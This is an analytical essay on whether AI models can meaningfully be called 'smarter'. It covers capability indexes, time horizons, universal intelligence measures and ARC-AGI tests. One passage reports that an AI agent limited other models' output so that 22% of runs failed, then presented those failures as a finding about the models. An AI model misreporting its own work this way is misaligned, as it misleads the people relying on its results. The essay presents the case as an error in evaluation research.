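### Current scores and real work

Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 23, 2026, Astra had risen from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166. Claude Opus 5.5 tied with Astra for first place at 169, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 at 166. The newsletter's November 11 issue gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. Less than a week later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. A near-tie on an index whose values move by a point or two is not a good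 reason to call either model smarter.

Hong also gave those two models and four others tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, with about the same background information as a new employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. But the work on every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected if a person had submitted it.

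One of Astra's mistakes shows how work can meet many criteria and still fail. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. In general, the AI systems did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment.

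This is a problem of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that people care whether a system can do mathematics, for example to file taxes or teach children, and not how it scores on any particular benchmark. The thesis suggests that many flawed benchmarks can together give a better estimate than one. Combining them helps with errors that differ between benchmarks, which tend to cancel out, but not with errors that the benchmarks share. Hong and colleagues point out that developers often limit benchmarks to tasks that are easy to grade, and a composite of such benchmarks will underrepresent judgment no matter how many it includes.

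The tests of real work show that a model can rank first on the ECI, even with a record score, and still fail at ordinary office work. This isn't evidence that the index ranks models wrongly, since Fable 5.1 and Astra were close on the index and tied at Epoch AI's tasks.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, uses a scale with a more concrete unit, the time people take to complete a task. It measures this time for each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds on 50% of tasks, which is called the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take people two hours.

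The equation has the same form as the one behind the ECI:

probability of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task and h is the model's time horizon. The logarithm of h replaces capability, and the logarithm of t replaces difficulty. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Steady growth in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, although both measures can rank models in the same order.

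Treating the time horizon as an amount of intelligence gives strange results. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The upgrade added 426 minutes, so if capability were proportional to the time horizon, it would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was about 1.3 doublings, which seems a more sensible size for one upgrade.

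Lewis suggests that the growth is exponential because of how theTIME people need for a task changes with difficulty and ability. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need tends to grow exponentially, and a less able person takes a constant multiple of a more able person's time. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's engineers completed tasks from the organization's codebase about ten times faster than the people it had hired to provide human baseline times. METR warns against applying results from its fairly tidy software tasks to other kinds of work.

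### Why general capability has "no good y-axis"

The problem with time horizons is part of a more general one. Claims that a new model is a big leap, or that progress is speeding up, require an interval scale of capability. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI. We can measure benchmark scores, the ability to answer benchmark questions, and how long a task a model can complete, but these are only related to capability, and they may stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

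Scores can still rank correctly despite such distortion. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50% better. The ranking requires only that better mathematicians tend to score higher on the test, while the 50% figure requires an almost exact relationship between score and mathematical ability.

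The ECI's intervals depend on the assumed curve. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, improving from 50% to 60% on a benchmark is a gain of about 0.4 units, while improving from 89% to 99% is a gain of about 2.5. If the curve were instead a straight line from 0% to 100%, the two gains would be equal. The data give little reason to prefer one such curve over another. Lewis cites a comparison in the research paper behind the index, in which a logistic curve and a straight line with flat ends fitted the scores almost equally well.

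Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. The claim about impressiveness is itself doubtful. In an early version of the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the later step less impressive. The index's developers suggested that sparse data on the older models might explain the discrepancy. Lewis thinks the intervals are only a product of the modeling assumptions.

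Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture. A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks around existing models. A benchmark is useful to developers if it distinguishes between current models, so its difficulty and slope follow the state of the art. For example, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt.

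If AI progress slowed while designers produced benchmarks that separated models over increasingly narrow ranges of capability, scores could keep rising at the same rate. The equation is meant to correct for this by estimating each benchmark's slope, but this works only if all the benchmarks' curves have the same shape, apart from their position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

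Lewis applies this to 2024, when progress on the ECI seemed to accelerate. Models trained to reason at length appeared that year, but so did many new benchmarks for reasoning, mathematics and coding. Benchmarks released from 2024 onward had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier ones. METR's trend also steepened around the time when models moved from its shortest tasks to longer ones, and the longer tasks may separate models more sharply. The tests could therefore explain both accelerations. Lewis admits that this evidence is far from conclusive, since newer benchmarks might really be steeper and the index might have corrected for the difference properly.

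AI models could be rated by how often one outscores another at programming, as chess players are with Elo ratings. These ratings predict how often one player will beat another, and a fixed difference in rating means the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale. But a model that wins 999 contests out of 1,000 may be only slightly better each time, so its record doesn't show that it is "1,000 times better at coding."

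### What remains of "smarter" and "much smarter"

The argument does little to undermine calling one model "smarter" than another when it is ahead across many tasks. That claim is only about which model ranks higher, and a wide lead is unlikely to depend on which curve Epoch AI chose. Close comparisons are less reliable, because adding several hard coding benchmarks to the index would favor a model that is good at coding and could move it past a close rival. Lewis accepts that rankings as well as scores can shift slightly in this way.

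"Much smarter" is harder to justify than "smarter" when only the order of the scores is meaningful. A few claims about the size of gaps hold on any scale that preserves the order. If Fable 5.2 is ahead of Astra and Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1, then Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1 must be larger than its lead over Astra. But Fable 5.2's lead over Astra, 5 points on the October and November figures, isn't necessarily larger than Astra's 3-point lead over Fable 5.1. Stretching the lower part of the scale could reverse that comparison without changing the order of the models.

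Counting the models in between is no substitute, because the count depends on how many models companies release. A company could reach the same level with one greatly improved model or a hundred small upgrades.

We can still make rough judgments of size. Lewis notes that the United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, and that few people would doubt the second gap is larger. Similarly, we can call one model much smarter than another if the gap looks large on every scale anyone finds plausible. Claims that AI has become twice as smart, or that progress has doubled in speed, require more than rough judgments. Lewis recommends replacing them, where possible, with questions whose answers have units, such as how much more people will pay for the new model or how many security incidents it causes.

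### One scale for people and models

Even if a single axis can order AI systems, it can't order AI systems and people together. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models do the opposite. An index that gives each test-taker a single capability can't rank people above these models on one test and below them on the other, whatever difficulties it assigns to the tests.

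In September 2026, researchers published an extension of the index with four axes. Each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has a positive loading on every ability, a₁ to a₄. Apart from an allowance for guessing, the expected score is σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d), where d is the benchmark's difficulty. Strength in one ability can therefore make up for weakness in another. The researchers included nine levels of human performance, from the average person to committees of experts, and named each axis after the benchmarks most closely aligned with it.

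| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Graduate-level science, advanced mathematics | Above every human level |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks in software and freelance work | About level with a skilled generalist |
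| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody ran these tests on the newest models |

The models' lead on the science axis has a lot to do with recall. On a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, experts in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The researchers caution that such tests reward broad recall of a field more than the ability to do science.

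The data were too sparse to determine the axes alone. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. The researchers fitted the model ten times with an algorithm that samples plausible values, and the runs produced two different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers added two assumptions. The first ordered some of the human levels on every ability, so that an expert, for example, had to be at least as good as a skilled generalist. The second favored placing each new release in a family of AI models above the previous one, though the data could outweigh this assumption. With three axes instead of four, the runs disagreed even under these assumptions.

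The second assumption is a reasonable guess about how companies release models. But when a new model has few scores, the four-axis ranking rests partly on the assumption that the new model is better than the old one, so it is weak evidence for that claim.

Even in the final version, four of the ten runs disagreed with the other six on the human levels and on 18 older or smaller AI models. The best AI models had probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence according to the six runs, but not according to the other four. Both groups fit the scores equally well, so we can't tell from these data which is right.

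The four-axis model predicted left-out scores far better than a single axis. This supports separating the abilities, though it is weaker evidence that these four are the right ones. Once the abilities are separate, calling a model "smarter than a person" requires either showing that it leads on all of them or deciding how to weight them. Two AI models can also have different ability profiles, as the "Claudiness" component suggested, but people and models differ so much that no single ordering can rank both.

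### Performance bought with training data

A critic can accept every benchmark score and still deny that the higher-scoring system is smarter, because developers can raise scores by training a model on more examples of the tested tasks. Chollet distinguishes skill acquired this way from intelligence.

One version of this complaint is that benchmarks measure capability badly, since a model may have memorized answers from its training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites studies in which rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem sharply altered a model's performance. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. A defender of the conception should agree that such scores are misleading, because the tasks they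 are meant to cover include the reworded questions too.

Testing a system on a new task can partly check whether its success depends on knowledge from its training data. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. The game had been out for nearly a decade, so Astra's training data probably contained a great deal about it. Epoch AI's researchers therefore also tested Astra on the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, Astra won 35% of runs in the sequel and 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't show that Astra plays the sequel better. But its success in the sequel makes it unlikely that knowledge of the original game fully explains its results.

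The deeper version of the complaint applies even when the performance is real. Suppose a model learned to do accounts from an enormous number of examples and now does them reliably for new clients. A defender of the task-capability conception can reply that the clients want correct accounts and have no reason to care how the model learned to do them. People likewise choose a surgeon for the results of her operations, and don't discount those results because she needed years of practice.

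This reply is convincing when the user's tasks resemble those the system has already done well, but less convincing when the user will need it to do things nobody has tested. If two models get the same score and only one practiced on similar tasks, there is more reason to expect the other to succeed on something unfamiliar. So even a user who cares only about performance may need to know how much training went into a score.

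## The generality conception and performance across all environments

A list of tasks can't cover a system's future work if nobody knows yet what that work will be. The generality conception needs no list because it counts every task that a computer could set. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts with the informal definition that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

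### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent then chooses an action. Formally, an agent π gives the probability of each action after any possible history of the interaction, and an environment μ gives the probability of each observation and reward.

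One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. The agent guesses how many will land heads and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count can discover this and do better.

Legg and Hutter couldn't assume that every agent understands language, so they use rewards to convey the goal, as people do when they train animals. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so every V lies between 0 and 1.

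### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, and measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of that length has no program much shorter than itself. K(μ) is the complexity of a string that identifies the environment μ.

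The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter therefore specify a reference machine, which must be a universal Turing machine, meaning an idealized computer that can simulate any other. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, and an agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments with bounded total reward.

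The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter take this as evidence that intelligence includes using Occam's razor. An agent that expects simple patterns will tend to do well when simple environments count most.

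They also worked out how some simple agents would rank. An agent that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation should beat one that acts at random. An agent that remembers two turns should do better still, since it can learn, for example, to alternate between two actions. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below even the simplest of these learning agents, because it can play only chess, a single, fairly complex environment with little weight.

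This measure looks like the best candidate for what "smarter" should refer to. It gives every agent a number, so any two agents can be compared and the order is transitive. Unlike a score on the general factor, the number doesn't depend on which other agents exist. Nobody has to choose the tasks, and the formula has no terms for human senses, languages or school subjects. Legg and Hutter leave open whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

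### How the reference machine affects the ranking

The formula does not specify the reference machine, so it does not fix the weights. Suppose there were only two environments. Agent A earns 0.4 in the first and 1.0 in the second, while agent B earns 0.9 and 0.1.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Υ with lengths of 3 and 5 bits | Υ with lengths of 5 and 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
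| A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |

Suppose agent A scores 0.4 in the first environment and 1.0 in the second, while agent B scores 0.9 and 0.1. If the environments' shortest descriptions are 3 and 5 bits long, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A's total is then 0.4/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.081 and B's is 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.116, so B is more intelligent by this measure. On another machine the lengths could be reversed, and A would then lead 0.138 to 0.041 even though neither agent had changed. B leads only if the second environment's description is at least one bit longer than the first's.

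The choice of universal machine can change the ranking, even though it changes K by at most a constant. This bound holds because any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed program. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that researchers in algorithmic information theory therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. But a constant of 100 bits in K can change the weights by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and in the example, a change of two bits reversed the ranking.

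Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

### What Leike and Hutter proved

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be. They used a slightly wider class of environments and discounted future rewards, so Υ still lies between 0 and 1. Two of their results concern the measure directly.

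- For any computable agent π and any ε > 0, there is a choice of universal weights under which Υ(π) is within ε of the highest possible score.
- AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest Υ for a given choice of weights. For any AIXI and any ε > 0, there is another choice under which it scores at most ε, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.

Universal weights are positive for every environment and add up to at most 1. The proofs rely on how easily new universal weights can be made from old ones. Multiplying all the old weights by ε and giving the remaining 1 − ε to a single environment leaves every environment with some weight, so the new weights are universal too.

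Leike and Hutter lower AIXI's score by giving the extra weight to an environment where rewards depend only on the agent's first action. If that action is the one AIXI would take, the agent gets a reward of 0 forever, and if it is any other action, the agent gets 1 forever. AIXI therefore gets nothing from this environment and at most ε from all the others together, while an agent that takes a different first action scores at least 1 − ε.

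Raising an arbitrary agent π to near the top takes a subtler environment. It behaves like the original mixture of environments as long as the agent acts as π would, and gives no reward after the first deviation. Under the new weights, departing from π is worthwhile only if following π would bring very little future reward. The best possible agent therefore copies π for as long as the rewards matter much, so π scores almost as well as the best agent. With the right weights, even an agent that does nothing can get close to the maximum intelligence score.

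The same technique can reverse the ranking of any two agents that ever behave differently. If A and B choose different actions after some history, A ranks first when nearly all the weight goes to an environment that produces this history and then rewards only A's choice. Moving that weight to an environment that produces the same history but rewards only B's choice puts B first. If a claim that A is smarter than B had to hold for all universal weights, no such claim would be true.

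Dominance can't rank agents either. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is dominated when all computable environments count, because for every agent there are environments that give it high reward and its rivals low reward. Even an agent that acts at random does better than Legg and Hutter's learning agents in some environment. The ranking therefore depends entirely on how the environments are weighted. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states formally that being maximally intelligent means being optimal for a particular choice of weights.

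### The search for a natural machine

A defender can reply that these weights are absurd, since nobody would build a reference machine whose shortest programs punish one particular agent. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural. But it is difficult to say what makes a machine natural without appealing to taste.

Markus Müller tried to avoid an arbitrary choice of universal machine. He considered how likely each machine is to simulate each other one, given the length of the program it needs, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists. Another idea is to require short simulation programs between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then the standard machine has to be chosen. This requirement may also exclude few machines. For ε = 0.01, one of Leike and Hutter's rigged machines can simulate the ordinary machine with a program of just 7 bits.

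Simulation in the opposite direction takes a longer program, because the program has to include a description of the favored agent. This is somewhat reassuring for a language model with billions of parameters, since a machine rigged to give it a nearly perfect score would have to contain something close to the whole model. But a machine rigged only to reverse the ranking of two models would just have to contain a description of one exchange in which they respond differently.

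*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls intrinsically desirable properties of machines elusive and proposes symmetry as a candidate. Symmetry could, for example, fix the random agent's score at the midpoint of the scale, but many machines would meet that condition and could still give other agents different scores. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on a minimal machine. This would give "smarter" a definite meaning, though by convention, as an agreed list of benchmarks would.

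Another option is to allow only environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter's examples depend on irreversible mistakes, such as a first action that leads to zero reward forever. In recoverable environments, an agent that is optimal for its weights and values distant rewards enough eventually approaches the best possible performance, whatever the weights are. But the ranking of two ordinary agents can still depend on which of these environments count most.

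### Tests that approximate the measure

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the definition into a working test. Its reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added a ninth for randomness. They generated programs at random, treated each as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned. Short programs come up more often in random sampling, so the average needs no further weighting. A random bit in each program determines whether the rewards are reversed, which gives an agent that acts at random a score of zero.

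When each trial lasted 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as expected, from one that only tracked average rewards up to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer came first, because its complex model of the world was slow to learn. The ranking therefore depended on trial length as well as on the machine. Changing the number of symbols on the tape, or the order of observation and reward, made little difference. But these are small changes to a single machine, and Legg and Veness describe their result as one data point.

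Another approach is to choose environments that discriminate well between agents. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes a test that starts with easy environments and adapts their complexity and speed to the agent. The score reflects how far the agent gets rather than its average performance across all environments. In a trial of a simplified prototype, people did not clearly beat basic learning algorithms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype didn't measure intelligence properly. It left out features such as noise, social behavior and complex patterns. Still, if we reject a test because people don't win, we are using our everyday concept of intelligence to correct the formal one.

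The newest test in this tradition works on current language models. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, asks models to continue sequences such as the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols. Its reference machines are themselves small language models. The difficulty of a sequence is the lowest value, over all hints that work, of

cost of the hint in bits + log₂(number of tokens needed to use it)

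A hint is a phrase that enables the reference model to continue the sequence, and tokens are the pieces of text that the model processes. A hint takes more bits when the reference model assigns it a lower probability. In practice, another model searches for a good hint, and the hint it finds gives an upper estimate of the difficulty.

Hernández-Orallo tested twelve models. For the ten that appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, ability on this scale correlated with the index at 0.76. The study also ran the procedure with three reference machines. The table gives the difficulty, in bits, at which a model's fitted accuracy falls to two-thirds.

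| Model | Reference machine Qwen3-8B | Reference machine Qwen3-14B | Reference machine Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 194 | 129 | 125 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 119 | 128 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 167 | 116 | 130 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 166 | 116 | 122 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 69 | 59 |

Haiku 4.5 is far behind the other four on every machine. Sol leads on both Qwen machines but trails Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on Phi-4. This reversal isn't strong evidence about these models, because each machine accepted a different set of only 32 to 51 sequences, and Sol regains a narrow lead on Phi-4 if the cutoff is one-third accuracy. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 also ran with a fallback for questions they would otherwise refuse, so their figures may partly reflect other models. But the pattern is what we would expect if switching between reasonable reference machines reorders only models with similar scores.

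Hernández-Orallo calls the scale a ratio scale, because zero bits means no difficulty and each additional bit doubles the search effort. But the effort is relative to the reference machine, so a claim that one model is "twice as able" as another also depends on that machine. Legg and Hutter also criticized an earlier version of this test for being passive. Continuing a sequence doesn't require a system to explore, or to act and deal with the consequences.

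### A measure that nobody can compute

No program can compute K for every string. A search may find shorter and shorter descriptions of an environment, but in general it can't confirm that it has found the shortest. Υ is therefore uncomputable as well.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition isn't a test, and they use randomness as an example. A random sequence has no regularities, but nobody can check for every possible regularity. If we defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could design a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to keep the strict definition and improve the tests. They also suggest replacing K with a computable measure that includes running time, as Hernández-Orallo's test does.

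This is a good answer for anyone asking what "smarter" refers to, because a claim can be true even if no one can establish it. Uncomputability limits our evidence about which agent has the higher Υ. The choice of reference machine is a worse problem, because until one is chosen there is no fact about which agent has the higher Υ.

### Whether reward captures intelligence

Υ measures how much reward an agent gets, so ability that the agent uses for something else doesn't raise its score. Leike and Hutter's example is AIXI's "twin sister", which uses the same powers to earn as little reward as possible. It has the lowest score of all agents, although scoring that low is exactly as hard as scoring very high. Many people would call it brilliant and perverse. Legg and Hutter would answer that intelligence that an agent doesn't apply to its goal can't be observed and has no practical consequence.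 That answer works better for an agent that does nothing than for one that fails on purpose.

Success can also come from luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out $10 notes and hands one over each time you answer "yes", but will shoot you if you say "yes" in the thirteenth round. A player intelligent enough to notice that "yes" earns money will die, while one who misses the pattern may survive. Υ deals with this by averaging over many environments, in most of which noticing the pattern helps.

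Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, points out that results on different tasks may not be commensurate, so averaging them may not make sense. A reward of 0.4 in a maze may not be the same achievement as a reward of 0.4 in a translation task. He proposes setting a standard of acceptable performance for each task and comparing tasks by how much search it takes to meet that standard. Many ordinary tests also fit badly into a format in which agent and environment take turns. A test of response time, for example, depends on the pauses that this format leaves out.

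### All environments and the ones we meet

The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learning or search methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem has the same weight. For example, if a method predicts three bits, one at a time, and all eight sequences are equally likely, it gets 1.5 right on average. This is true even of the method that always guesses 0, which is perfect on 000. One method can be better than another only if some sequences have more weight than others. If 000 and 111 have most of the weight, repeating the last bit seen is a good strategy.

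Some critics conclude from the no-free-lunch theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume all environments are weighted equally, while their measure gives simpler environments more weight. This is correct, but it means that the ranking of agents comes from that weighting. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of their measure and shows that the original is unbiased only if the reference machine is constrained in some way.

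The measure needs a reason to give simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor's success in science, one possible defense of it, is evidence about our own world. It therefore supports giving weight to environments like ours more than to every environment that a short program can generate.

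A system that performs better across all environments can still do worse at a particular real-world task. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that you would not want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. Google's driving system starts with much knowledge about roads and would drive better, though it would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving. Legg and Veness consider a reference machine that closely resembles the real world, so that each challenge is weighted by about how likely it is in reality. This would make the measure more relevant, but someone would have to decide which challenges the world contains and how often they occur. The generality conception would then face the task-capability conception's problem of choosing tasks and weights. With language models as reference machines, the weights come from human culture, and Hernández-Orallo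 acknowledges a bias toward English and the West.

### Applying the measure to two language models

To compare GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 by Υ, we would first have to choose a reference machine and an interface that turns an environment's signals into text. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo require that an interface neither add information about the task nor hide any. This would be hard to guarantee, given how much the harness changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

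On a simple machine, the result would be a poor measure of how well these models do the work people use them for. Almost 40% of the acceptable programs that Legg and Veness generated had ten symbols or fewer. An environment that includes a large body of software and the people who use it might take many thousands of bits to describe, and even at 1,000 bits its weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. One model could be far better than the other at programming, law and medicine and still score lower because it was slightly worse at tiny artificial games.

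A good score in such games would still show how well a model works out unfamiliar rules. A wide lead on several simple machines that researchers had chosen in advance would be good evidence that a model adapts better to simple, unfamiliar environments, though a narrow lead on one machine would not be.

Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, does not depend on how a model acquired its abilities. They accept that an impossibly large table of precomputed answers would count as highly intelligent if it succeeded across enough environments. Learning quickly during the test does raise an agent's score, because an agent that learns sooner collects more reward. But a model that has practiced on a billion similar games scores the same as one that earns the same rewards without any practice.

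## The skill-efficiency conception and the cost of learning

The skill-efficiency conception measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns practice into skill. Suppose two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that neither has seen before. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, counts the one that ends up more skilled as the more intelligent. By the same reasoning, if both reach the same skill but one needed ten times as much practice, the other is more intelligent, even though they would score the same on any test of the finished skill.

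Chollet's reason is that developers can give a system as much skill as they like through training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it and can probably learn other things. A chess program's skill isn't evidence that the program can learn, because its programmers may have learned the game and built in what they knew. On this view, skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new things.

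### The definition and its terms

Chollet uses four terms to make his definition exact.

- Scope: the tasks on which we judge the system, with a value attached to skill at each. Chollet wants tasks that matter to people, and rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of a single absolute scale for all intelligence.
- Priors: the share of a task's solution that the system already contains before it starts to learn. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.
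- Experience: the relevant information that the system receives while learning and has not yet absorbed. If a fast learner masters a task in 10 steps, another 90 repetitive steps add nothing to its experience. A slow learner that still needs those 90 steps is charged for all 100.
- Generalization difficulty: how much the simplest program that performs perfectly in training would have to change to do well on the test. It is zero if that program already passes.

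Chollet illustrates the last term with points on a line. In training, a system learns that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits both points labels positive numbers "true" and negative numbers "false". This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one would succeed.

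In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the scope. Suppose A and B both reach the required skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. A needs experience of 0.2 and B needs 0.5. With value and skill set to 1, A scores 0.6/0.3 = 2 and B scores 0.6/0.6 = 1. The full formula also weights each course of learning by its probability, so a system that reaches the required skill only half the time gets about half the credit.

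Priors, experience and generalization difficulty are all ratios of the lengths of shortest programs. The formula is therefore uncomputable, like Legg and Hutter's measure, and its values can change with the reference machine. Chollet means the formula as a guide for research and for building tests, not as the one true definition of intelligence.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Chollet sets three conditions for comparing the intelligence of two systems. Both systems must be able to learn the same tasks. The comparison must use a fixed threshold of skill that both can reach. The systems should also start with similar priors. The formula could in principle correct for a difference in priors, but nobody can measure them well enough to do so. If these conditions hold, the system that needs less experience on average to reach the threshold is more intelligent.

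Chollet writes, "Comparing maximum realized skill does not constitute an intelligence comparison." By this standard, most of what companies publish when they release a model does not compare intelligence, and neither do composites such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, because they measure how well a model performs and not how efficiently it learned to do so.

Very few pairs of AI systems demonstrably meet the conditions. The first two are manageable, since the leading models take on much the same tasks and researchers can pick a threshold that both models pass. Checking the third requires knowing what each model learned in training, and the leading developers keep their training data secret. Two of their models may well have similar priors, but outsiders can't establish it. One model at two levels of reasoning effort clearly meets the conditions, as do two learning algorithms that researchers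 train from scratch on the same data, but people who ask whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's latest model is smarter don't have such pairs in mind.

Chollet addresses this by designing tests that require only knowledge everyone has. But he wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes should not take it, and a language model trained on much of the internet has far more extensive priors than any such test assumes. Comparisons between such models therefore depend on the weaker hope that the tasks are unfamiliar enough for the additional knowledge to be of little use.

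### From grid puzzles to unfamiliar games

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The only prior knowledge the puzzles require is what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people may be born with. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires longer chains of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

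Both tests give only a few examples for each puzzle, but they can't control how much a model has practiced beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how a developer could have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. The foundation believes something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the test's code for colors, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 may therefore reflect efficient learning, a lot of practice or both.

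ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The foundation keeps most of the games private and makes these different in kind from the 25 public ones, so that practice helps less.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If people need h actions to complete a level and the AI system needs a, the system's score for that level is

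(h / a)²

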